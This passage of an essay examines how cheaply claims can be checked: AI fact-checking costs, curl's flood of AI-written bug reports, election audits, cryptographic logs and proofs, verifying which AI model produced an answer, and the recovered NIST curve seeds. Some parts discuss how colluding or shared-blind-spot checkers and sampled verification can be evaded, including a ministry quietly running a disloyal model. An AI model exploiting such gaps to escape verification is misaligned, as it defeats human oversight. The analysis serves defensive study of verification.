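The agreement rate is 82% for *a* = 0.9 and 52% for *a* = 0.6. If two checkers agree 82% of the time and are better than chance, each must be right about 90% of the time.

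When this method chose among its answers, the older model Llama 3.3 70B averaged 87.7% on a set of reasoning and mathematics tasks, about as good as OpenAI's o3-mini. Running so many checkers takes a lot of computation, so Saad-Falcon and colleagues trained one very small model to imitate the checkers' combined score. It kept 98.7% of the accuracy and used up to 99.97% less computation for checking. Training the small model requires running all the checkers first, but only once.

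This is the most encouraging of these results for a newspaper or court with a small budget. However, the estimate assumes that the checkers err independently. If they all miss the same trick, they agree on the wrong verdict, and their agreement counts as evidence of accuracy. An actor can search for such a trick in advance, as with a single judge model.

### The price of fact-checking an article

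The models in these mathematics studies were trying to give correct answers. Someone writing a false news article can skip the research that a checker has to do. *VEX-Bench* (Huang, Wu and colleagues, 2026) compared the cost of generating 5,880 false or misleading articles with the cost of checking them. Seven AI models wrote the articles on 60 topics in fields such as health, politics and finance. Some articles were invented, and others distorted true reports. An AI agent running on Claude Sonnet 4.6 then checked them with web searches.

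The table gives average costs per article in US cents for four of the seven models and for all of them together.

| Model that wrote the article | Writing | Checking | Web search's share of checking | Checking ÷ writing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 4.34 | 15.48 | 9.44 | 3.6 |
| GPT-5.4 | 1.24 | 16.87 | 10.51 | 13.6 |
| Qwen3.5-Flash | 0.14 | 20.67 | 13.79 | 147 |
| Grok-4.1-Fast | 0.13 | 21.60 | 14.36 | 169 |
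| All seven models | 1.45 | 17.86 | 11.46 | 12.4 |

The ratio of checking cost to writing cost varies so much mainly because some models write very cheaply. Writing costs differed by a factor of more than 30, while checking always cost between 15 and 22 cents. Huang and colleagues used the same checking model throughout, so the ratio of 169 compares one of the cheapest writing models with a fairly expensive checking model. A newspaper could use a cheaper checking model but would still have to pay for web searches, which made up about two thirds of the checking cost and on average cost eight times as much as writing the article.

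The prices are estimates. Huang and colleagues counted 2.5 cents per search, one commercial provider's rate. At that rate, the search costs correspond to four or five searches per article. They estimated the model's cost from the length of its transcripts. The averages exclude cases in which a model refused or did not return a usable article.

An article usually contains several claims. If it has five, the average check costs less than four cents per claim. A reader who only wants to know whether the article is reliable may stop at the first false claim, but confirming that the whole article is true requires checking all five.

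The agent could not settle some claims because that would have taken an expert or records that are not public. An accusation of secret surveillance, for example, can't be settled until somebody gets access to the archive. The searches still cost money, so 17.86 cents is the price of an attempt, whether or not it produces a verdict. The invented articles also tended to combine real institutions with made-up people. Confirming that an agency exists is easy, but it does little to show whether an expert quoted in the article works there.

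### Short answers that take long to find

The fact-checking agent had to find its own evidence, so the price in VEX-Bench covers both searching and checking. The BrowseComp benchmark separates the two better. According to *LakeQA* (2026), it has 1,266 questions whose answers are short facts that are easy to confirm but take many web searches to find. Like the maker of RSA-896, the question writers started from the answer, then added conditions until only that answer fitted. They made sure that a few simple searches would not reveal it and that another person could not find it within ten minutes.

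*LiveBrowseComp* (2026) reports results from May 2026 in which 11 models with the same search tools answered between 51% and 77% of the BrowseComp questions correctly. Models released since then may do better. Part of this success did not come from searching, since one model, MiniMax M2.5, found the right answer to 44.5% of the questions within four attempts without web access.

To keep models from answering from memory, the researchers wrote 335 new questions that depend on obscure facts from the previous 90 days. Without search tools, every model scored below 2% on them. With search tools, the models scored between 28% and 43%. GPT-5.4 scored 43.2%, down from 72.1% on the old questions. The new questions were no harder for people, who solved 31% of them and 30% of the old ones. People had to spend at least two hours on a question before giving up.

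Making four attempts at each BrowseComp question instead of one raised scores by about 8 to 13 percentage points, provided that someone could pick out the right attempt. MiniMax M2.5 answered 60.4% of the questions correctly in an average attempt, but found the right answer at least once in four attempts for 73% of them. For DeepSeek V4 Pro, the figures were 61.4% and 69.8%.

Picking out the correct answer takes more work than its length suggests. A grader with the answer key only has to compare two names, but someone without it has to check whether a proposed name meets every condition in the question. *FineVerify* (2026) describes a method that does this by splitting each question into smaller ones. It produces about 13 per question for a version of BrowseComp with a fixed collection of documents, so four candidate answers require about 52 small checks. Making sure that no other name fits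 would require another search. For the new questions in *LiveBrowseComp*, reviewers had several models suggest alternative answers, then checked these by hand.

Answers to questions that ask for a complete list are even harder to check. If a question asks for every unlawful order in an archive, each order listed may be easy to confirm, but the claim that none is missing is an absence claim. *Breaking the Evaluation Paradox* (2026) notes that when such a task is hard for an AI system, it is just as hard for people to compile the correct list and verify that it is complete.

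Finding an abuse of power is harder than answering BrowseComp questions, where the model knows that an answer exists and which conditions it meets, and a search engine has indexed the relevant pages. Even with these advantages, models can overlook evidence they have retrieved. *LiveBrowseComp* examined this in four models, which used a document supporting the right answer less than a third of the time after retrieving it. They mostly searched for support for their own guesses, which is a poor way to find an abuse that nobody suspects.

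### How many false claims exhaust a checker

An actor who can't prevent a newspaper from receiving true reports can hide them among false ones. A newspaper that spends $1,000 a month on AI fact-checking can check about 5,600 articles at 17.86 cents each. The actor can generate that many for $81 at 1.45 cents each, or for about $7 with the cheapest writer in the table.

When checking capacity is limited, additional false claims can reduce the number of true ones found. Suppose a newspaper can check 100 tips a month and receives ten true ones. If it also receives 90 false tips, it can check them all. If it receives 990 false tips, it can check only 100 of the 1,000, and if it can't tell true from false in advance, it will find an average of one of the ten true tips.

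If checking one claim costs *c* and a share *g* of all claims is true, confirming one true claim costs *c*/*g* on average, because the checker also has to check false ones. In the example, *g* falls from 10% to 1%, so the cost of each confirmed tip rises tenfold. Like padding in the archive, false tips raise the cost of finding a true tip but not the cost of checking it.

### The curl bug bounty

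The maintainers of curl, a free program for transferring data, have experienced such a flood. curl has perhaps thirty billion installations, according to *curl up 2026 summary* by Daniel Stenberg (2026), who leads the project. In April 2019 the project began paying rewards for reports of security flaws through the platform HackerOne. Of the first 477 reports, received over five and a half years, 15% described real security flaws. Stenberg reports in *The end of the curl bug-bounty* that the share fell below 5% in 2025 because many people were submitting worthless AI-written reports, and reports without obvious signs of AI were getting worse too.

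Bad reports had long been harmless because the curl team could dismiss most of them within minutes, but a long and plausible report takes much more time. Stenberg estimated that three or four people each spent between half an hour and three hours on a report, or 1.5 to 12 hours in total. If 15% of reports describe real flaws, the team has to read about seven to find one, which takes 10 to 80 hours. At 5%, it has to read 20, which takes 30 to 240 hours. Some team members had only three hours a week for curl, and in one week eight worthless reports arrived.

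The project tried several remedies:

- HackerOne lowers a user's reputation score after a bad report. This did little, because new users had no reputation to lose and could open another account.
- A form asked people to declare whether they had used AI. The news site LWN reports that this worked for three or four reports, after which people stopped admitting it.
- Bans failed for the same reason as reputation scores. Public ridicule worked to some degree, but not well enough.
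- The team considered charging a fee or deposit but never tried it. Stenberg expected trouble with international payments and refunds, and feared losing some people with genuine findings.

The curl project stopped paying rewards at the end of January 2026. It then took reports on GitHub for a month, which turned out to be a mistake, and returned to HackerOne in March, still without rewards (Stenberg, *curl security moves again*, 2026).

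The reports then became much better. "The slop situation is not a problem anymore," Stenberg wrote in *High-Quality Chaos* (2026), although almost everyone now used AI. According to daily.dev's summary of that post, 15% to 16% of reports again described real flaws. Ending the rewards may have helped, but AI tools were improving at the same time, so it is hard to say how much.

However, the team's workload did not fall. By late May 2026, more than one report arrived per day, twice as many as in 2025 and four to five times as many as in 2024, according to a post by Stenberg that Willison (2026) quotes. Seven reports a week take 10.5 to 84 hours at the earlier estimate of 1.5 to 12 hours each. In the week of Stenberg's April 11 email, the team received seven and confirmed one. Each real flaw also needs a fix and a public notice. Good reports can therefore overwhelm a project just as bad ones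 can, though they also make the program safer.

So far, AI has helped more with finding flaws in curl than with reducing the work of checking them. The security company AISLE says curl adopted its AI tool to examine curl's own code. That may leave fewer flaws for outsiders to report, but it doesn't sort the reports that arrive. Another AI scanner produced 45 findings, all of which people had to assess. The team confirmed five as security flaws and classed 36 as ordinary bugs, Stenberg writes in *curl on OSS-Scanner* (2026). His explanation of the changes to the reporting rules does not mention AI triage as a remedy.

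Since October 26, 2026, the project has asked people to report minor and medium flaws in public. Anyone can now comment on whether a report is right and how serious the flaw is, Stenberg explains in *Scrutinize our assessments*. This spreads the work of checking over more people but doesn't reduce it, and attackers get a little longer to exploit a flaw before users receive the fix. Stenberg said the change was entirely due to the "avalanche" of reports, which he saw no end to.

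The curl team was mostly dealing with people who wanted a reward or thought they were helping. Neither ending rewards nor requiring a deposit would deter an official who floods a newspaper with false tips to hide a surveillance order. At $5 per tip, 5,600 false tips would tie up $28,000, which a government can easily afford. A clerk who wants to remain anonymous, however, may not dare to pay anything.

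Asking for better evidence works against both kinds of flood. About 200 automatic tests run on each proposed change to curl's code before anyone on the team has to look at it, and Stenberg says that bad AI-written proposals have not been a problem there. For security reports, he asks for a *reproducer*, a small program that the team can run to see the flaw. This certificate shifts work from the checker to the person making the claim. A newspaper can likewise start with the tips that name a file or a date. But a clerk who overheard the official give the order by telephone has no such evidence to send, so that tip would stay at the bottom of the pile.

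## Records and computations built to be checked cheaply

Much as Stenberg asks for a reproducer, a law can require a powerful party to keep records that outsiders can test quickly, before anyone suspects it of anything. Elections are the best-developed example. The officials who run the count work for the state, and the state's leaders may be on the ballot, but a few people with dice and a calculator can often check the result.

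### Auditing an election with dice

Most American voters mark a paper ballot, which a scanner counts. A *risk-limiting audit* tests the scanners' result against the paper. Officials draw ballots at random and read them by eye until the sample gives strong evidence for the reported winner or they have counted every ballot by hand. The *risk limit* is the largest chance that the audit confirms a wrong winner. With a risk limit of 5%, a wrong result has at least a 95% chance of leading to a full hand count, which corrects it.

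Suppose the scanners report that Reed beat Cole by 60% to 40%, a margin *m* of 20%, or 0.2. A common method called BRAVO works like a series of bets:

1. The auditor starts with one imaginary dollar.
2. Before each draw, the auditor bets a share *m* of the money that the ballot is for Reed. If it is, the money grows by a factor of 1.2. If it is for Cole, the money shrinks by a factor of 0.8.
3. With a risk limit of α, the audit confirms the result once the money reaches 1/α dollars. For a limit of 5%, that is $20.

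If Reed didn't win, at most half of the ballots are for her, so the bets are fair at best. Someone who starts with $1 and makes only fair bets has at most a 1 in 20 chance of ever reaching $20, so the risk is at most 5%. If Reed won by 60% to 40%, the money tends to grow. After 150 ballots, 90 for Reed and 60 for Cole, it is 1.2⁹⁰ × 0.8⁶⁰ = 20.5 dollars, and the audit stops.

When the reported result is right, each ballot adds on average about *m*²/2 to the natural logarithm of the money. The audit therefore needs, on average, about

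2 ln(1/α) / *m*²

ballots. For a risk limit of 5%, this is roughly 6/*m*².

Officials need to check far fewer ballots if the scanner recorded how it read each one and they can find the matching paper. They then look for misread ballots instead of estimating the candidates' shares. A misread ballot changes the margin by at most two votes, which happens when the scanner credits a vote for Cole to Reed. To create a false margin of 1%, the scanner must therefore have misread at least 0.5% of the ballots. By the sampling formula, about 920 draws have a 99% chance of finding at least one misread ballot. *Auditing Australian Senate Ballots* (2016) gives a rule of thumb of 10/*m* ballots, where *m* is the margin, for a risk limit of 1%, provided that no errors turn up.

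| Margin | Reading ballots, 5% risk limit | Reading ballots, 1% risk limit | Comparing ballots with the scanner's records, 1% risk limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 150 | 230 | 50 |
| 12% | 420 | 640 | 83 |
| 1% | 60,000 | 92,000 | 1,000 |
| 0.1% | 6 million | 9.2 million | 10,000 |

The number of voters doesn't appear in either formula. *The ATHENA Class of Risk-Limiting Ballot Polling Audits* (2020) lists how many ballots each state would have had to draw after the 2016 presidential election for a 90% chance of finishing a BRAVO audit in one round. California, with a margin of 32%, needed 99. Hawaii, with a margin of 35% and less than a thirtieth as many voters, needed 86. Florida, with a margin of 1.2%, needed 65,051. That is 657 times California's sample, close to the 26² = 676 that the formula predicts for a margin 26 times smaller. The size of the electorate matters only when the sample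 would be a large part of it, as in a village with 1,000 voters and a margin of 1%, which would have to count every ballot.

Other stopping rules behave similarly. *ClipAudit* (Rivest, 2017) stops the audit when the winner's lead in the sample is at least β times the square root of the number of ballots drawn, where β is a constant fixed in advance. With a margin of *m*, that happens after about β²/*m*² ballots. An observer needs only two tallies and a pocket calculator to follow the audit.

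Texas began its first mandatory audit of this kind in November 2026, according to *Texas launches audit of Senate race results after Democratic sweep* (Radcliffe, 2026). A 2021 law requires one for statewide elections held after August 2026, so officials carried it out without any allegation of fraud. James Talarico won the US Senate race, one of those audited, by about 1.19 million votes, or 12 percentage points. By the formula, a 5% risk limit would mean reading about 420 of roughly ten million ballots. Sixteen states already use such audits.

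Close races take much more work to audit. In 2020 Joe Biden won Georgia by about a quarter of a percentage point, a margin for which the formula gives a sample of roughly a million ballots. The state instead counted all five million by hand and confirmed that he had won. After the 2026 midterms, Georgia audited 20 contests and counted over a million ballots. Focal News' *Georgia's Largest-Ever Risk-Limiting Audit Confirms 2026 Midterm Results With 99.98% Match* (2026) reports a 99.98% match with the original results. Wide margins would not require counting so many ballots, but in past audits Georgia has drawn whole batches instead of single ballots, which may explain the number.

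Georgia rolled dice in public at the State Capitol to choose which ballots to count by hand, according to Focal News' *Georgia to Hand-Count Random Ballots in Statewide Audit of Midterm Results* (2026). The dice serve the same purpose as the secret random column in Freivalds' test. A cheat who knew in advance which ballots people would read could falsify only the others.

Someone could also tamper with the paper ballots before auditors draw the sample. *Bernoulli Ballot Polling* (Ottoboni, Bernhard and colleagues, 2018) proposes starting the audit in the polling places on election night, before anyone knows the margin. Each ballot independently has a fixed chance of entering the sample. With a 1% chance per ballot and a risk limit of 5%, such an audit would have had at least a 99% probability of confirming the 2016 presidential result in 42 states. In a state with a wide margin, auditors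 read many more ballots than necessary, but nobody has to list or transport the ballots first.

The audit confirms only that the paper ballots support the reported winner. If officials lose a box of ballots from a hostile district, the audit cannot sample those ballots. For audits that draw from the scanner's records, *Sublinear Risk-Limiting Audits from Direct Ballot Selection and Statistical Ballot Manifests* (2026) cites a proof that the risk limit holds as long as there are at least as many records as ballots. Somebody therefore has to count the ballots independently of the scanner. The sample also cannot show that a ballot came from a real voter, or that nobody threatened that voter.

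### Fingerprints and public logs

Changing the scanner's records after the dice are rolled would also defeat the comparison. The defence is to publish a commitment to the records before the roll. Kilian used a commitment to fix a long proof in place, and the same method works for any file.

A *hash function* turns a file of any length into a short number called its fingerprint, typically 256 binary digits long. The same file always gives the same fingerprint, and changing one letter gives a completely different one. Nobody knows a practical way to find two files with the same fingerprint. Trial and error takes about 2¹²⁸ attempts, so even an actor with enough compute to try 10²⁴ fingerprints per second would need about ten million years.

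A fingerprint alone doesn't always keep the file secret. If the file contains only the word "approved" or "refused", anyone can compute both fingerprints and see which one matches. The owner therefore adds a long random number to the file before computing the fingerprint. To *open* the commitment later, the owner reveals the file and the random number, and anyone can repeat the calculation. Some commitments hide their contents even from a reader with unlimited compute, but any commitment that does this would let an owner with unlimited compute find a different file and random number that also match.

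*SOBA* (2011), a design for election audits, publishes the recorded votes contest by contest and uses commitments to hide which ballot each vote came from. If officials published complete ballots, a voter could mark minor contests in an agreed pattern to prove to a vote buyer how they had voted. After a sample of ballots is drawn for the audit, an official reveals the random numbers used in the commitments for those ballots only. Observers recompute the commitments, look up the matching records and compare them with the paper ballots.

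Under SOBA, if the draw selects a ballot that officials can't find, the auditors treat it as a vote for the runner-up. Missing ballots therefore make it harder to confirm the result, which gives officials a reason to keep the paper ballots safe.

A ministry with ten million files can publish a single number that covers all of them. It combines the files' fingerprints in pairs, fingerprints each pair, and repeats this until one number is left. To prove that a particular file belongs to the archive, the ministry hands over the file and 24 fingerprints totaling 768 bytes, which are enough to recalculate the final number. If it publishes a new number every day, each with a short proof that the new archive contains the whole of the old one, the result is an *append-only log*, a list the ministry can add to but can't remove entries from without detection. Web browsers rely on public logs of this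 type to catch wrongly issued website certificates.

Checking the log takes almost no compute, but it requires some coordination. A ministry could show one version to a court and another to a newspaper. The court and the newspaper can rule this out just by comparing the day's number, which is 64 characters long in the usual notation.

Suppose an official filed an order in March to watch a political opponent, and a court opens an investigation in June. With a log, the official can no longer delete, alter or backdate the order undetected. Deleting it, for example, would leave a fingerprint in the log for which the ministry can't produce a file. But the log doesn't help the court find the order among the other files, and it has no record of any order the official gave by telephone.

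### Proving that a secret order followed the rules

Opening a commitment reveals everything in the file, which is a problem if the file has to stay secret for years. A *zero-knowledge proof* convinces a checker that a claim is true and reveals nothing else.

The school that has to fit 50 exams into ten time slots can serve as an example again. Suppose it has a timetable without clashes and wants to prove this without showing the timetable:

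1. The school shuffles the names of the ten slots at random and publishes a commitment to each exam's slot.
2. The checker picks two exams that share a pupil.
3. The school opens those two commitments, and the checker confirms that the slots are different.

Because of the shuffle, the checker sees two different random slots and learns nothing about the real timetable. If the timetable has a clash, the checker has at least a 1 in 1,225 chance of picking it, since there are 1,225 pairs of exams. The school repeats this with a new shuffle each time, and after 17,000 rounds a false claim has about a one in a million chance of going undetected. A computer can translate any claim in NP into a puzzle of this kind, so every such claim has a zero-knowledge proof. Newer methods replace the thousands of rounds with a single message.

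Frankle, Park and colleagues (2018), in *Practical Accountability of Secret Processes*, designed a system that applies these tools to secret surveillance in the United States. The law they consider allows police and other agencies to obtain people's data from technology companies, often with a court order that the public can't see. In 2016 Google received 27,850 such requests, covering 57,392 accounts. Courts seal the orders so that suspects don't learn of them, then often forget to unseal them. A citizen who wanted to know whether an agency had watched her would have to discover that a sealed record existed in one of many courthouses, confirm that the seal had expired and ask for the record. Stephen Smith, a federal magistrate judge, had proposed attaching a public cover sheet with basic facts to each order.

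Frankle and colleagues replace the sheet of paper with entries in a public append-only log:

1. A judge who signs an order publishes a commitment to it, together with the date on which the seal expires.
2. The agency sends the company its request for data. It publishes a commitment to the request and a zero-knowledge proof that the request matches the order, for example that both name the same email address.
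3. The company publishes a commitment to the data it handed over, with a proof that it supplied only what the order and the request covered.
4. When the seal expires, the judge opens the commitment. If the judge forgets, anyone who reads the log can ask for the order.

If pointing to a particular order would reveal too much, the agency can instead prove that its request matches one of the orders from the past month.

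In 2016, police arrested a Brooklyn prosecutor who had forged judges' signatures for about a year to eavesdrop on a love interest. A forged signature on paper can fool a company, but with the log, the company would have found no entry from a judge, and the prosecutor could not have produced a valid proof without one.

The courts can also publish totals without revealing individual figures. Suppose a judge has issued seven orders. The judge picks eleven random numbers and a twelfth that brings the sum to seven, then sends one number to each of the twelve regional appeals courts. Each appeals court adds up the numbers it receives from all the judges, and the twelve sums add up to the national total. No appeals court learns any judge's figure unless all twelve share what they received. This is a simple case of *secure multiparty computation*, in which several parties calculate a result from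 data they keep secret from each other. Frankle and colleagues tested their more general version at the scale of the federal judiciary, which has roughly 900 judges, and found it fast enough.

Frankle and colleagues assume that agencies and companies may lie but that courts follow the procedure. They acknowledge that no technology can force the log to match events. If an agency skips its entry, the company can report this, and the agency can likewise report the company. If the two collude, both can skip their entries. Frankle and colleagues then rely on a later trial, in which a judge should ask whether the log contains the right entries before admitting the data as evidence.

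This safeguard works for ordinary criminal cases, but not against an official who spies on an opponent to learn their plans and will never present the recordings in court. If the ministry taps the line itself, no company is involved that could report it. The proofs also don't show whether the judge was right to approve an order. An earlier paper, Goldwasser and Park's *Public Accountability vs. Secret Laws*, deals with a harder version of the problem, in which the legal rules themselves are secret.

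No US court appears to have adopted the system. Its cryptography existed in 2018, and each courthouse would have needed only a computer terminal and some storage. Secrecy may explain some of the hesitation, since even an entry showing that a judge in a quiet district had approved surveillance could warn a criminal group. Agencies also have little reason to ask for more scrutiny.

### Three ways to check an AI computation

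AI models do more and more of the work that a court might want to check. If a court examines a model for secret loyalties and approves it for use in the ministry, the ministry could still run a different model and claim that the answers came from the approved one. Ordinary customers have a similar worry, because a company that sells access to a model can save money by quietly using a smaller one or by *quantising* it (storing its numbers less precisely).

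There are three approaches, and each begins with a commitment to the model's *weights*, the billions of numbers that determine its behaviour. In the first, the operator attaches a cryptographic proof to each answer. In the second, *refereed delegation*, two operators do the same computation and a referee settles their first disagreement. In the third, a checker reruns a random sample of the computations. The table lists the resources needed by one system of each kind: FlashProve (Anthropic, *Progress on provable inference for large language models*, 2026), Verde (Arun, St. Arnaud and colleagues, *Verde*, 2025) and Token-DiFR (Karvonen, Reuter and colleagues, *DiFR*, 2025).

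| Method | Cost to the operator | Cost to the checker | Who has to cooperate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cryptographic proof (FlashProve) | 70 to 95 times the usual GPU time | About 17 seconds on an ordinary CPU for 1,024 tokens | The operator |
| Refereed delegation (Verde) | At least two full runs, each about 60% slower than usual | About a hundredth of a run, and only if the results differ | Two operators with the same model and data, at least one of them honest |
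| Re-running a sample (Token-DiFR) | Nothing extra | One run per sampled answer, on a trusted copy of the model | The operator, who has to share the weights, prompts and random seeds |

**Cryptographic proofs.** The FlashProve figures come from Constantin (2026), *Anthropic's FlashProve can prove which AI model really answered you*. Anthropic tested the system on Meta's open model Llama 4 Maverick, which has 400 billion weights. A single H100 chip produced proofs for about 110 tokens per second, whereas the only earlier proof for this model took 14.3 hours for 1,000 tokens. Each proof is about 19 megabytes and reveals nothing about the weights.

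Solberg (2026), in *Sable*, presents a similar system that covers a model's whole reply, including the random choices between possible next words. Making the proof for a 4,096-token request to a model with 32 billion weights took 92.5 seconds on one GPU and cost 6.4 cents. According to Solberg, FlashProve checks only one token per proof by default, and it doesn't check the random choices. An optional setting checks every token of a reply by a looser standard.

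The work needed to produce a proof of a computation has fallen quickly. In February 2025, Arun and colleagues still put it at at least 10,000 times the work of the computation itself. For Sable, the factor is 41 to 50.

Checking these proofs can take longer than running the model, though. Sable's check took 19 seconds on one CPU core, while the GPU ran the model on the same request in about two seconds. Solberg expects a better-written checking program to take a few seconds. The checker saves mostly on equipment and access, because an ordinary computer is enough and the checker never needs the weights. A newspaper could check a ministry's model this way without owning a GPU.

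These proofs work only with whole numbers, while AI models normally use rounded decimals, whose sums can differ in the last digits depending on the order in which a chip adds them. The operator therefore has to run a whole-number version of the model. Sable's version of the 32-billion-weight model chose a different next token from the original at about one position in seven and scored 1.4 percentage points lower on a broad knowledge test. Sable's proofs also aren't zero-knowledge. About 20,000 of them would reveal the weights, so the system suits open models or auditors whom the operator trusts.

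In *FlashProve-Next*, Song (2026) tries to avoid the whole-number version. The operator runs the model as usual, commits to a record of the computation and proves that a random sample of its steps is correct within rounding error. With 315 sampled steps, an operator can still get just under half of the computation wrong and pass. Lowering that share to a tenth takes 2,073 samples and about 6.6 times the work. Song argues that the sample would reveal common ways of saving money because they affect most of the computation. The sample would miss an official's change to one sentence in one answer.

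*Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference* (2026) describes a method that needs even less computation but gives up part of the cryptographic guarantee. It commits to the values a model computes internally and reveals a few of them for checking, assuming that a different model would produce recognisably different values. For a model with seven billion weights, the commitment took 5.8 milliseconds and the check 12 milliseconds. An older system with full cryptographic proofs needed 388 seconds to prove and 2.4 seconds to check. However, the lighter proofs contain some of the model's weights.

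**Refereed delegation.** Verde doesn't need a proof unless two operators give different results. Suppose both train a model for a million steps and end up with different weights. Each sends the referee fingerprints of its weights at 100 evenly spaced points. The referee finds the first point where they differ, and both operators send 100 fingerprints from the interval just before it. Three rounds narrow a million steps to one. The referee then finds the first operation in that step whose result is disputed, such as a matrix multiplication, and carries it out. This resembles cross-examination in a debate, except that nobody has to know where the mistake is, because comparing fingerprints reveals it.

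The method fails if both operators are dishonest and agree on a false result, because the referee sees no dispute and accepts it. Honest operators also have to get exactly the same result on different chips, which ordinary software doesn't guarantee. Arun and colleagues wrote a library that fixes the order of every addition, which accounts for most of the extra 60% in the table. *EigenAI* (2026) also requires identical results, because a difference of even one bit between honest operators would look like fraud.

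Finding a second operator is the main difficulty with a secret government model. A ministry is unlikely to give its weights and archive to an independent body, and if it picks the second operator itself, the two may collude. A court could appoint an operator and bind it to secrecy, but the court would need the authority to make the ministry hand them over.

Karvonen and colleagues show that a checker can verify an AI model's answers by re-running a sample of them, even if the results don't match exactly. Models usually choose each token (a word or part of a word) partly at random, but a starting number, the *seed*, determines the random part. If operator and checker use the same model, prompt and seed, over 98% of the tokens match exactly, and the few exceptions are near-ties. The checker measures how far each token is from the one it would have chosen, and averages this over many tokens.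 With 300 tokens, the method distinguished a model quantised to 4 bits from the genuine one almost perfectly. The checker can process a finished answer about three to five times as fast as the operator wrote it, so re-running 1% of the answers takes 0.2% to 0.3% of the operator's compute.

As with inspecting surveillance orders, checking a 1% sample of answers has a 99% chance of missing a ministry that uses a disloyal model for a single decisive answer. If the ministry uses it for 100 answers, the chance of missing all of them falls to about 37%.

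The outputs of more elaborate systems are harder to reproduce, for example when a model searches the live internet and the search results change. *Threshold Choice, Not Sample Size, Bounds Trustless Verification* (2026) studies checks that accept a new result if its similarity to the old one is above a threshold. Two honest checkers can reach opposite verdicts when the similarity is close to the threshold, and drawing more samples doesn't resolve the disagreement. For single models, *Bit-Exact AI Inference Verification Without Performance Tradeoffs* (2026) reports a way to simulate a chip's rounding in software, so that a checker can reproduce the chip's results exactly. The method is intended for inspectors checking monitored chips under an international agreement.

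Such inspectors would have to see the weights and the prompts. Song points out that customers of a closed model never see either, so they must rely on proofs or trust somebody else. A ministry's prompts may include intercepted calls, which the opponent would be unlikely to want more people to read.

### The power to demand a record

All three methods check only computation that the operator has declared, so none of them detects a second model on an unlisted computer. Lui (2026), in *Why we shouldn't go all-in for inference-only verification*, notes that plans to restrict data centres to approved models need separate measures to account for undeclared computation. David (in Somerville) (2026), a self-described non-expert, considers the technical tools not yet ready to deploy in the overview *Recent work on AI workload verification*. For now, a treaty to pause AI training would probably mean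 shutting data centres down and relying on inspectors and satellites. An inspector who counts the chips in a building provides an independent check on computation, as an independent ballot count does for an election, but needs permission to enter.

An operator can also refuse to supply a proof and give a technical excuse. For instance, Sable's whole-number model isn't defined for certain extreme inputs. Solberg found no such inputs among millions of tokens of real text, but an operator could claim to have met one. Anybody can test that claim on an open model by running the input, but if the model is secret, the checker needs either the weights or a rule that an answer without a proof doesn't count.

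In the inequality *S* + *C* ≤ *B*, good records lower the checking cost and can also lower the search cost. To test the Texas result, officials had to find a few hundred numbered sheets of paper in known boxes. The actor bears the cost of keeping the records. The measured checks took seconds and cost cents, so a lack of compute would rarely stop a court or a newspaper. They are more likely to lack the legal power to make the actor produce the record, to let somebody inspect what lies outside it, and to penalize silence.

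If the ministry has to publish the number that sums up its archive every day, anyone can confirm when it misses a day. A legislature could also adapt SOBA's rule for lost ballots and treat every surveillance order without a log entry as unlawful. This would not uncover an order given by telephone, but the technician who received it would know at once that it was illegal.

Such rules have to exist before the conflict they are meant for. When Texas passed its audit law in 2021, five years before the Senate race it applied to, neither party could know which of them would want the result confirmed. If a parliament waits until it suspects the government, the government may by then have the votes to block the law.

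## How hidden wrongdoing has been found: encryption standards, leaks and tips

Most hidden wrongdoing happens where no law has made the actor keep records that outsiders can check, so somebody has to find evidence in whatever the actor left behind. The difficulty can vary enormously, as two suspected *backdoors* show. A backdoor is a hidden weakness that lets its maker read other people's encrypted messages. Both cases concern encryption standards that the US standards agency, NIST, published with numbers supplied by the National Security Agency (NSA), which intercepts communications for the US government. The NSA did not explain where its numbers came from in either case.

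Both standards use *elliptic curves*. For this purpose, an elliptic curve is the set of whole-number pairs (*x*, *y*) that satisfy an equation such as

*y*² = *x*³ − 3*x* + *b*

in arithmetic modulo a large prime. There is a rule for adding two points on the curve to get a third, so one can multiply a point *Q* by a number *s* by adding *Q* to itself *s* times. Shortcuts make this fast even if *s* has 77 digits. The encryption is secure because nobody knows a practical way to do the reverse on an ordinary computer, which is to work out *s* from *Q* and *sQ*.

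### The seeds of the NIST curves

NIST published its elliptic curves in 2000, and one of them, P-256, now helps secure much of the web. Some values of the coefficient *b* might make a curve easy to break, so the standard uses a hash function to derive *b* from a 160-bit number called the *seed*. Nobody can choose a *b* and work back to a seed, but the NSA could have tried many seeds until it found a curve with a weakness that only it knew about. Anthropic's *Claude reveals ECDSA curve origins* (2026) notes that the agency did not explain or justify the seeds.

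The best clue came from Jerry Solinas of the NSA, who had made the seeds. He recalled hashing a joke sentence, something like "Jerry deserves a raise." He had since lost the sentence along with his old computer, and none of the similar phrases he tried gave the right result. He died in early 2023. That autumn the cryptography engineer Filippo Valsorda, in *Announcing the $12k NIST Elliptic Curves Seeds Bounty*, offered $12,288 for the sentences, tripled if the winner gave it to charity. He said he didn't care how anyone found them. The method didn't matter because checking an answer would take only a few hash computations.

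In October 2026 an Anthropic employee gave the problem to an unreleased research version of Claude. According to Faridi (2026), in *Anthropic’s Claude AI Resolves Decades-Old Mystery Of NIST Elliptic Curve Seeds*, the employee didn't mention the joke sentence, and the model had the answer in under 30 minutes. Owen (2026), in *What the solved NIST P-256 seed mystery means*, summarises how it worked:

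1. Claude guessed that the seeds came from an ordinary random number generator of the kind supplied with programming tools in the 1990s.
2. It wrote a program to test whether pieces of each seed looked like consecutive outputs of such a generator. In some seeds for a less common type of curve, every 32-bit piece began with a zero, which had a 1 in 5,810 chance of happening by accident. One standard family of generators, drand48, can produce this pattern.
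3. The seeds for P-256 and similar curves preserve less of each output. Claude used a known algebraic method to reconstruct the generator's internal state from what was left.
4. It ran the generator backwards to its starting number, which turned out to be the time on the computer's clock.

All ten seeds for curves of this type, five from NIST's standard and five from an older one, come from six clock readings between May 1997 and April 1998, not from a joke sentence.

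Anyone can repeat the calculation for P-256. They start the generator with 871696354, the number of seconds from the beginning of 1970 to 01:52:34 UTC on August 16, 1997, then split its output into 20-byte candidates and compare the 1,842nd with the published seed. A laptop can produce the required 36,840 bytes in less than a thousandth of a second. In *The NIST Elliptic Curves Seeds Bounty Has Been Claimed* (2026), Valsorda reports that he confirmed the result with his own short program and paid out the bounty. Checking why the generator's user rejected earlier candidates takes longer, because it requires counting the points on each curve. That was at the edge of what researchers could do in 1997, but ordinary software now needs only minutes.

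The match can't be a coincidence. Two years have about 63 million seconds, so 10,000 candidates for each second give about 6 × 10¹¹ numbers that might match. There are 2¹⁶⁰ possible seeds, so the chance that one of these numbers would equal the P-256 seed by luck is less than one in 10³⁶.

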